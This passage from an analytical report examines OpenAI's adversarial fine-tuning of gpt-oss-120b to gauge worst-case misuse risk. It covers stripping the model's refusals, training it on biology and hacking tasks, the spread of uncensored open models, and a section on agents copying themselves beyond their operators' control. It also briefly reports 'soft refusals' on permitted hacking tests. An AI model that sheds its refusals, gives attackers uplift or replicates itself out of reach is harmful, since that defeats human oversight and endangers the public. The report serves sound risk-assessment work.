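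OpenAI did not publish the altered weights and described the training only in outline. Its researchers judged that sharing this outline would help attackers less than it would help everyone else. That seems right at least for the first stage, removing refusals, since outsiders had been doing this to open models for two years.

### Raising the model's biological ability

In the second stage, the researchers kept training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, this time on biological tasks and with a web browser. OpenAI had found in earlier work that browsing substantially improves a model's results on such tasks. The training data combined public question sets, OpenAI's own collections and a synthetic set of laboratory protocols (written procedures for experiments) with deliberate mistakes. In early tests, the model had fallen furthest short of the experts at finding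 mistakes in protocols.

The researchers then used four tests. Three of them contain no openly malicious questions and measure abilities that both an attacker and an ordinary scientist would need.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
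| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down | 80% for the answer most experts chose; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers that find the error in a published protocol | 54% for the experts' consensus; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about errors in protocols that scientists used themselves and never put online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the baseline |

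The baselines come from small groups of scientists with doctorates. According to OpenAI's model card, 19 took ProtocolQA and 12 took TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study from 52 protocols, partly because models can sometimes look up the answers to questions about published protocols.

Across the four tests, gpt-oss could generally match or beat experts at answering written questions about dangerous biology, but it could not match good experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave this weakness as a main reason the model fell short of High. It also pointed out that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people need help with what they see. An attacker could try to get round that limit by having a second model describe photographs, but the study did not test this.

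#### The comparison with o3

OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below High relied heavily on a comparison with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 on three of four tests and led by one point on Tacit Knowledge, a gap too small to mean much. In the model card, o3 leads on all four, probably because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card reports on the released one.

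The finding that gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, or slightly less so, supports OpenAI's conclusion but leaves a narrow margin. It depends on the earlier judgement that o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold. METR described o3 as close to that threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its next strong product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

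#### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering knowledge of particular pathogens, the methods of molecular biology, faults in virology experiments, and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

That lead over DeepSeek is small, and part of it may come from the set-up. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that the browsing tool it paired with DeepSeek's model introduced some uncertainty. Beyond the four tests, SecureBio also ran longer design tasks, agent tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers. Overall, it found that o3 was still more reliable and went into more depth than the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

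Written tests like these have since become less useful for telling strong models apart. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off and found that the model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. It called the results on longer, agent-based tasks strong but less conclusive. OpenAI reported the gpt-oss results in its own paper and model card, whereas SecureBio published the GPT-5.5 assessment itself. SecureBio has also published principles for working as an independent evaluator.

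### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had tried to weaken gpt-oss in biology from the start. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several other biology datasets by about half. If these steps had worked well, the weights would have held less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract.

To measure the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained without that reduction. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better on biology, but the two models got similar scores. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had brought no easy gains in safety. They added that an attacker might likewise gain little, at least quickly, by training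 the model on the missing biology texts.

This is a rough experiment, because the two models may differ in many ways besides their biology data. It also measures the effect of halving some data, which is much milder than removing dangerous material entirely. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rates removal as a strong defence against adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues mention that an attacker might get further by training the model on the documents the filters had caught.

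### Hacking

In biology, OpenAI worried mainly about novices, but in hacking it expected most of the catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to remove bottlenecks and attack more targets at once. To help such groups, a model has to carry out attacks, not just answer questions about them.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". They used 264 challenges that were at high-school or university level or had no assigned level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that published solutions.

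The extra training raised scores on the professional hacking challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scores within three percentage points of o3. OpenAI judged both models to be well short of High capability in hacking.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons why fine-tuning helped less with hacking than with biology. Most of the gains in biology had come from ending refusals and from browsing, and neither mattered for hacking. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it ignored the browser 74% of the time, and the browser turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model managed its time badly, waited on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early, and general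 training had already worked on those habits.

If removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology, an attacker with much less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed might achieve most of it. This is far from certain, because the browser result depended on OpenAI's own training.

#### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also let a model try again and again. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice they are not independent, because a model that has misunderstood a challenge tends to misunderstand it again. Wallace and colleagues therefore fitted a formula with a second parameter, α:

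$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is smaller, each new attempt adds less than the one before. If p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker's chance of success passes 75% after 14 independent attempts, or after about 170 attempts when α is 0.5.

From gpt-oss's scores on the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published source code for weaknesses on its own machines, where failures waste only time and computing. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the owner.

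The figure is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. It uses one success rate for a whole set of challenges, though the model may solve some at once and never solve others. It also extrapolates a long way if it rests on anything like the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card. The distinction between private and live targets is more reliable than the figure. It also matters more for open weights, because a company hosting the model could notice a customer who made 367 attempts to break the same program.

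#### The ranges, with and without hints

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and link several steps together. In one, the model must exploit a flaw in an online shop and then move between several machines. The researchers rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and expected a security professional could solve them all.

No model solved any of the five scenarios unaided. OpenAI's two documents differ on whether any model succeeded when testers gave it hints, which were rough plans for reaching the goal. Wallace and colleagues report that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model succeeded with them. OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints".

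The sentence about hints was already in the model card PDF dated 5 August, so OpenAI published two incompatible statements on the same day. If the model that succeeded was gpt-oss, the difference between the near-final and released versions might account for this. One of the sentences may also be carelessly worded. Neither document contains an explanation.

The discrepancy hardly matters for a novice, who could not write the plan. It matters more for skilled attackers, who could write one and whom OpenAI considered the main danger in hacking. A model that can follow an expert's plan through a network might save the expert a lot of work. The ranges were also simpler than a real company's network, so success with hints would still have been far from a serious attack.

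### What the study left out

OpenAI's framework tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, including its own improvement. A model counts as High if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this because it judged the model to be far from that level and expected little gain from more training, since gpt-oss had already been trained on a great many software and research tasks.

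OpenAI ran the ordinary tests in this area on both the released model and the version that no longer refused. Gpt-oss scored only two points below o4-mini on a test that uses real programming tasks from OpenAI's own engineers, though no model in the comparison was near the threshold. Skipping fine-tuning seems reasonable on that evidence, but it assumes that the fine-tuning would have failed, and the rest of the study was meant to check assumptions of that kind.

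The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, or give them the same tools, although they had made gpt-oss as capable as they could. They used prompts to get around the rival models' refusals where necessary. To partly make up for the unequal comparison, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appeared to run on DeepSeek's model, to estimate how much browsing would add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they were underestimating what an attacker could do with the rival models.

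This bias makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing open models than it was. Because that counts against release, it somewhat strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the added risk was small. The bias does not affect whether gpt-oss had reached High, which depends only on the model's own scores.

The study also did not test people using the fine-tuned model. High capability in biology is defined as real help to novices, but OpenAI measured the model's own answers and compared them with those of experts. Meta had tested people, but they used a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been maliciously fine-tuned. A trial of novices using the fine-tuned model would have come closest to the definition, but it would also have been slow, expensive and possibly dangerous, which may be why neither company ran one.

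*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release, which gives OpenAI's approach at least some support as a standard. It also lists other changes that someone with the weights could make, such as merging the model with another, editing individual facts or behaviours, or removing parts of the network. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, which it considered the most suitable technique. It did not maliciously fine-tune the 20-billion-parameter model because it assumed the larger model was more dangerous.

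### The limits that the researchers acknowledged

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the model, partly because their datasets were fairly small and patchy. For hacking, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real "zero-days", which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. An attacker with a good private collection might do better.

The software around the model was also simple. Gpt-oss had a browser or a terminal, but the researchers did not have one copy of the model track the overall plan and assign tasks to other copies, an arrangement that had improved results in earlier work. They mention specialised security software and combinations of several models as further options. Gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, so better software of this kind seems more promising to an attacker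 than more training on security.

OpenAI did try several less resource-intensive ways to get more out of the model. In biology, it had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, which made no difference. In hacking, it trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and separately had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence that OpenAI had not missed an easy gain, though all the methods came from one team within a few months.

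Some scores had margins of error several percentage points wide, so the researchers often could not tell whether two models differed. A model's rank also depended on the test. The researchers noted that scores leave out practical matters, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it invents facts. A model that invents facts could badly mislead a novice, and one that runs cheaply on a single graphics processor may suit an attacker better than a stronger model that needs eight.

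### The outside reviewers

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. METR also received transcripts of tests on a version of o4-mini that had been through a trial run of the method. METR later checked the published paper, but in its account of the review it does not mention having access to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

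OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. In response, it corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance and ran all the models again. It also added synthetic protocols with mistakes to the training data and created TroubleshootingBench. The correction lowered scores, while the added training data gave gpt-oss a better chance to raise them, so the review did not push the results in one direction.

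OpenAI explained in the model card why it turned down the other three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test repeated with several attempts at each step, from which the model would pick the best. OpenAI had done part of this and expected little from the rest.
- Another wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.
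- A third suggestion was to work out how far an open model could fill the gaps where hosted models refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that hosted models seldom refused its test questions anyway, apart from those in Gryphon Free Response.

The last reply is true but shows a weakness of the tests. Hosted models seldom refuse the questions because most are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The recommendation concerned truly harmful requests, which a hosted model would refuse and a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss would not. That difference may be an attacker's main reason to use open weights.

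#### METR's part

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 in full and one in part. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of the six urgent ones. OpenAI acted on most of METR's requests for a stronger attack on the model, but on only two of its six requests for additional tests and benchmarks. The limit of 14 business days may explain the difference, because a new benchmark takes longer to build than a new training set.

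Under its nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR wrote that this process changed nothing of substance except the passage about the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR for advice on whether the tests were hard enough, but not on whether to release the weights or whether OpenAI's thresholds for High capability were right. METR's approval of most of the method is therefore good evidence that OpenAI seriously tried to find the model's limits, but it is not an endorsement of the release.

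### The unpublished thresholds

OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, because the company did not disclose its thresholds for biology and chemistry. Those thresholds may not be a single pass mark, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows "holistic judgment" alongside test scores.

On Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than a strong individual expert but lower than the consensus answers most experts chose, so whether it "passed" depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI described the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus in the model card, but as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the paper.

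The hacking results have a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues calculated the 367 attempts to estimate whether repetition alone could bring gpt-oss to High levels on capture-the-flag challenges, which suggests that 75% on the professional set is significant. The caption to their graph of the same data refers instead to a "50% professional human level", and it is unclear whether either number is a threshold.

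These concerns would matter little if gpt-oss were far from dangerous. That may be true in hacking, where no model completed a single cyber range unaided. In biology, however, gpt-oss was close to o3, o3 was close to the High threshold, and the classification depended largely on how well a model debugs protocols. gpt-oss scored below the experts on both debugging tests, so a reader who trusts OpenAI can accept that it was not yet High. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI set the requirement to beat the experts before it saw gpt-oss's results.

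In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues removed the abstract's statement that their findings had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They wrote instead that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". They may have made the change only to suit an academic audience. Outsiders can compare the new claim with the published scores, but they cannot see how much those scores influenced the decision.

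METR suggested that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. It recognised that new tests make this difficult, and proposed as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss when it sent the reviewers its draft, under the nondisclosure agreement that already bound METR.

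## Can tests before release replace corrections after it?

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would before releasing it, because it could not correct the model afterward. The result reflects what a capable team could get out of the weights with mid-2025 methods. Anyone can still download those weights, and people will apply newer methods to them.

Whether tests before release are enough depends on how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss was from a dangerous level in 2025, and on how much capability later methods add. The distance looked large in hacking, since no model completed a single cyber range unaided. It looked small in biology, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, which METR described as close to OpenAI's High threshold.

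### Why one strong test might be enough

A test's results can stay valid for years if the simulated attacker is stronger than most later attackers. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and access to OpenAI's own training system. Much of what outsiders learn to do with gpt-oss in 2026 or 2027 may therefore only match what OpenAI's researchers could already do in 2025. Wallace and colleagues also asked how much capability stronger elicitation might add, and how easily someone could use it once the model was released. The extra methods they tried added little.

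The weights also set some limit on improvement after release. A scaffold can organise, check and repeat a model's work, but the model still has to supply each step. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before release, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training to improve it in particular fields without changing its general ability much.

Some evidence from mathematics supports this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 of the 50 olympiad-style problems in the AIMO 3 contest over 21 runs. In each run, the model attempted every problem repeatedly, and its most common response counted as its answer. Varying the prompts, the randomness of the answers and the mix of strategies did not improve the score.

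However, the top entry in the same contest solved at least 46 problems. That is almost four standard deviations above the average of the 21 runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.7, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The winner may have used a different model. If the winner used gpt-oss, the model was considerably more capable than the first 21 runs suggested.

### A better scaffold within three months

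In October 2025, researchers at Nvidia used a new scaffold, without any retraining, to bring gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

The model wrote up to 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The researchers ran them on test inputs generated by programs the model had also written, and grouped the candidates that behaved identically. The model then compared pairs of candidates from different groups. The researchers submitted programs from the groups that won most often, within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

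The score rose from 332 out of 600 with 50 candidate programs per part to 447 with 5,000. The selection method mattered a great deal, because picking at random from the same 5,000 candidates scored only 300, and favouring programs whose outputs agreed with the majority scored 314.

OpenAI had tried majority voting on one multiple-choice biology test and found no improvement. Voting barely helped in Nvidia's case either. OpenAI also found that more computing at the time of answering did not improve the model's performance, but the Nvidia result suggests this may apply only to the ways of choosing an answer that OpenAI tried.

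Of the dangerous uses OpenAI studied, such scaffolds will probably help more with hacking, where gpt-oss seemed far from dangerous, than with biology. A computer can run thousands of programs and discard the failures, but fully checking a laboratory protocol requires doing the experiment.

They do weaken the reassurance that a hacker who needs hundreds of attempts would be noticed on a live system. A hacker with a good enough imitation of that system can weed out failed attempts in private and needs to risk only a few on the real one.

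Samadi and colleagues found that the gpt-oss models gained more from extra attempts than DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen 3 did. Comparisons between models may therefore give different results when each gets thousands of attempts instead of a few.

### Training methods that came later

Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before gpt-oss was released and before DeepSeek's R1 popularised reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning among open developers. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model built on the 8-billion-parameter version and trained with this method. Reinforcement learning raised its score on one cybersecurity test from 39.4% to 49.1%, and on another by 5.8 points to 75.3%.

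Its developers measured those gains against their own earlier fine-tuned version, so the figures show what the newer technique added to ordinary fine-tuning, not how far the model had improved on Meta's original. The tests also cover analysis more than attack. Still, Meta's 2024 uplift studies included no fine-tuning, so they could not have anticipated any of these gains.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses the term "capability overhangs" for abilities that simple changes bring out of a finished model. It cites work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above what was advertised, and it describes such overhangs as poorly understood in open-weight models. Gpt-oss may have a smaller overhang than Llama 3.1 did, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning both to train it and to attack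 it.

### How quickly refusals disappeared

Within two weeks of gpt-oss's release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a version of gpt-oss-20b with the reasoning behaviour removed. VentureBeat described its answers as freer and more uncensored. OpenAI had not included gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, in its adversarial fine-tuning.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs, found 3,471 models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other users had compressed and re-uploaded each one 2.4 times on average, in forms that run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month before a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

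10a Labs counted repositories, some of which may be near-duplicates, and classified them with a language model. In 41% of them, the model had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. Among the models of Western origin whose base model 10a Labs could identify, 52% were built from Llama and 15% from Mistral's models.

Removing one source does little to reduce this supply. One of the three largest re-uploaders has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but it accounted for only 936 of the 8,164 compressed copies.

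These figures support OpenAI's decision to test a version that did not refuse, and count against the approach in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for writing code. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, though it intended to explore it in future. But an attacker who cannot remove a model's refusals can download a copy from which someone else has removed them.

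The Meta report is dated May 2026, a month after Meta adopted a framework that calls for adversarial training before it publishes weights. The report rated the model moderate under the 2025 Framework, not the newer one.

### What outsiders have measured

Meta also tested the released gpt-oss-120b, for comparison with its own model. With basic tools and ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each, gpt-oss solved 11 of the 40 professional hacking challenges in the public Cybench set. It solved 2 of 12 exploitation tasks that Meta had written.

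It also failed to fully break into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta described the weaknesses in advance and supplied the result of any step the model could not complete. These results are consistent with OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was well short of having dangerous hacking abilities.

Meta noticed several "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss gave general advice about a challenge without trying to solve it. Wallace and colleagues had seen no refusals in their own hacking tests. The two teams used different tests, and it is easy to mistake a vague answer for a lack of skill. If soft refusals held the model back, a version without them might score higher than the one Meta tested.

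None of this tests OpenAI's worst-case estimate, because Meta did not fine-tune gpt-oss and gave it only two tools. As of November 2026, no outside group appears to have published a repeat of the adversarial fine-tuning, in biology or in hacking. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI was right, because a responsible laboratory that found a large gain in biology would hesitate to publish it, and an attacker would have no reason to.

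There are few similar studies to compare it with, either. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer that cannot test future methods might still build weights that resist them. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

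Many of the proposals apply after the main training. Some train the model to forget a dangerous subject, which researchers call unlearning. Others are meant to make further training on that subject work badly. Researchers often judge these defences by how many fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the weights) an attacker needs to undo them.

Teams that develop defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when a different team attacks them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

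Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as finding that results depend on the attacker's training settings and that a defence can withstand one kind of tampering but fail against another. Defences that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A claim that a safeguard is durable can therefore go out of date, as can a claim that a model is safe, because both rest on the attacks tried so far.

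Withstanding thousands of training steps may not protect a model much. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down more.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data looks more promising, because fine-tuning would then have to teach the model the subject from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien of *Deployment Corrections*), Casper and others, tested this on biological threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which filtering protected the model against harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added later.

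The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. Kyle O'Brien and Casper helped write both the paper on the experiment and the 2026 review that commends it, so support from unrelated teams matters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, rates filtering among the most durable defences available, citing several studies.

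A model trained on filtered data can still use knowledge it is given. In *Deep Ignorance*, such a model answered questions about biological threats once it had a textbook or paper containing the answers. Software later built around the model could supply such documents through a good search tool. Human experts search the web better than novices, so a model that lacks this knowledge may also make poorer use of what it finds, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

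Filtering also seems to work better for whole technical fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI's milder filtering had no measurable benefit in gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues take as a sign that the details of the filter matter a lot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effect of all these safeguards a key gap in the evidence. Current results suggest that thorough filtering of training data would do more than any other safeguard to keep a pre-release test valid, because it leaves less that a small amount of fine-tuning could later recover. It would help less against an attacker who already has the right documents.

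### An agent that runs without an operator

OpenAI's study assumed that a person would deliberately use the model to do harm. Another danger is an agent that someone starts and then abandons or loses control of. It might rent or take over computers, copy itself to them and keep running. Researchers call this autonomous replication.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists autonomous replication among the "research categories" that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. In its adversarial fine-tuning, OpenAI did not try to make gpt-oss better at surviving or copying itself.

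Some of the tests are still relevant. An agent needs hacking skill to take over other people's computers, and gpt-oss lacked it. But an agent with access to money could rent a server and download its own weights. It would mainly need to keep working for days without losing track, handling errors, restarting itself and paying its bills.

Gpt-oss managed its time and tools badly in OpenAI's hacking tests. Better scaffolds seem likely to fix such faults, so a reassuring test result on self-replication might go out of date sooner than one on biology. Hardware needs would slow self-replication somewhat, because each copy of the larger model needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

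Meta's 2025 Framework did not cover self-replication. Its 2026 report on the coding model covers dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons, along with a preliminary check for undesirable tendencies. None of the three companies appears to have reported a test of autonomous replication before an open release.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* omits loss of control from its list of risks because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than hosting does. It includes a commitment to add the risk if such evidence appears. However, it adopts limits from a companion framework that cover loss of control in any model.

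The lack of evidence that agents can copy themselves means little while developers are not testing for that ability. Open release may well not make an agent more likely to start copying itself, but it takes away the host's chance to switch the agent off early. This follows from how the weights are distributed, so no experiment is needed to show it.

### Repeating the test on the same weights

Repeating OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b one or two years after the model's release would settle much of this argument. The first year ended in August 2026. Outsiders could attempt the test without permission because the weights are public and have not changed. OpenAI is better placed to do it because it has the unpublished training data and knows its own thresholds.

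The testers would train the model twice, once with the 2025 recipe and once with the best methods, data and scaffolds available by then, and run both versions on the original tests. They would repeat the old recipe because a different team might get different scores even if methods had not improved. They would also have to check that answers had not leaked onto the internet since 2025. TroubleshootingBench should be the test least likely to have leaked, because its protocols were not available online.

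They should also decide beforehand what would show that the original estimate had failed. In biology, the obvious candidates are the two tests on which the fine-tuned model scored below the experts. If the new recipe took gpt-oss past 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, while the old recipe still fell short, later methods would have removed OpenAI's main reason for rating the model below High. In hacking, the equivalent would be completing the cyber ranges without hints.

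If repeating the test gave scores within the original margins of error, the case for relying on one strong test before release would be much better. That case would be strongest for models like gpt-oss, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, and for the one or two years the repeat covered.

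## Is it enough that a model adds little to what is already public?

OpenAI's second reason for publishing gpt-oss, besides its finding that the model was below High, was that people could already download models about as capable in biology, so the release would add little. Marginal risk, which OpenAI's researchers call "differential harm", is the risk a release adds to what is already available. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available. A dangerous model has high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

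### The argument at its strongest

Kapoor and colleagues base their method for judging open models on comparing what a model provides with what is already available elsewhere. They accept that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but point out that the same information is on the internet. If a company kept a model private because it could describe how a dangerous virus spreads, hospitals and researchers would lose a useful tool, while an attacker could still find the description in an encyclopaedia.

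Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing each kind of misuse. The analyst first names the attacker and the method, then describes the harm that already happens without open models and the defences that already exist. The analyst next looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said that those six did not show an added risk, but did not claim that they were wrong.

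Assessing marginal risk does not always favour release. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's photographs, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. They noted that better safeguards on future models would not help much here, because "already-released models will continue to be misused".

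They also warned that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh added benefits against added risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Which baseline the developers chose

A developer that claims its model adds little to what is already public must say what it is comparing the model with. Meta and OpenAI have each used several baselines, and only some of these rise when another company publishes a stronger model.

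| Where the developer used it | Baseline | Does a stronger public model raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's uplift studies of Llama 3.1, 2024 | The internet | Hardly |
| Meta's Framework of 2025, for uplift | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
| Meta's framework of 2026, for "net new" outcomes | What people could do without general-purpose AI | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, for High capability in biology | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No |
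| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, for differential harm | Open and hosted models available in mid-2025 | Yes |

OpenAI took the "net new" criterion from Meta but added a date, giving tools "available as of 2021" as its example of existing resources. Because the date is fixed, a model released in 2026 cannot be judged harmless by comparing it with one released in 2024.

Mensch said in 2024 that he saw no risk in open release. This was a claim about absolute risk, and Mistral did not argue from a baseline of what was already public.

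Moving baselines are easier to apply than absolute limits because a developer only has to run the same tests on two models and compare the results. An absolute limit requires deciding how much ability is too much, and neither Meta nor OpenAI has published a full set of numbers for that.

### OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues weighted differential harm more heavily than OpenAI had in earlier releases, citing the "lack of meaningful post-release interventions." They did not spell out how one led to the other. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI can accept a dangerous ability in a hosted model and control it with filters, monitoring and account closures, so the main question is whether those controls work. Open weights have no lasting controls to assess, so the remaining question is how the world would differ if gpt-oss were released.

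Permanence partly supports this reasoning. DeepSeek cannot withdraw R1, so attackers will have it next year whether or not OpenAI publishes anything. A hosted model is a less reliable baseline because its developer can tighten its filters or retire it. For biology, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. OpenAI could later make those methods harder to use on o3, but it could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

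A developer that worries about permanence should consider absolute risk as well as what its own model adds. Published models stay public, so the total ability available to everyone can rise but not fall. If gpt-oss adds more than the tests found, nobody can take the addition back, and the next developer will count gpt-oss as part of its own baseline.

Comparing a model with what is already public can make release harder or easier, depending on how a company combines that comparison with a danger threshold. If a model must both stay below the threshold and add little, release is harder, because the company would hold back a model that was below the threshold but far ahead of anything public. If adding little can excuse a model above the threshold, release is easier. OpenAI used the stricter combination for gpt-oss, at least on paper. It asked whether an attacker could bring the model to High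 and then, "even without reaching High capability", whether the release would significantly advance open models in biology. But giving differential harm "higher weight" is compatible with either combination, and OpenAI did not say what it would have done with a model that was High but no better than its rivals.

#### A baseline that moved during the study

Partway through the study, OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to a comparison that already included DeepSeek's R1-0528. Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking on 25 July, eleven days before gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so R1 was the only other open model in its outside tests of gpt-oss.

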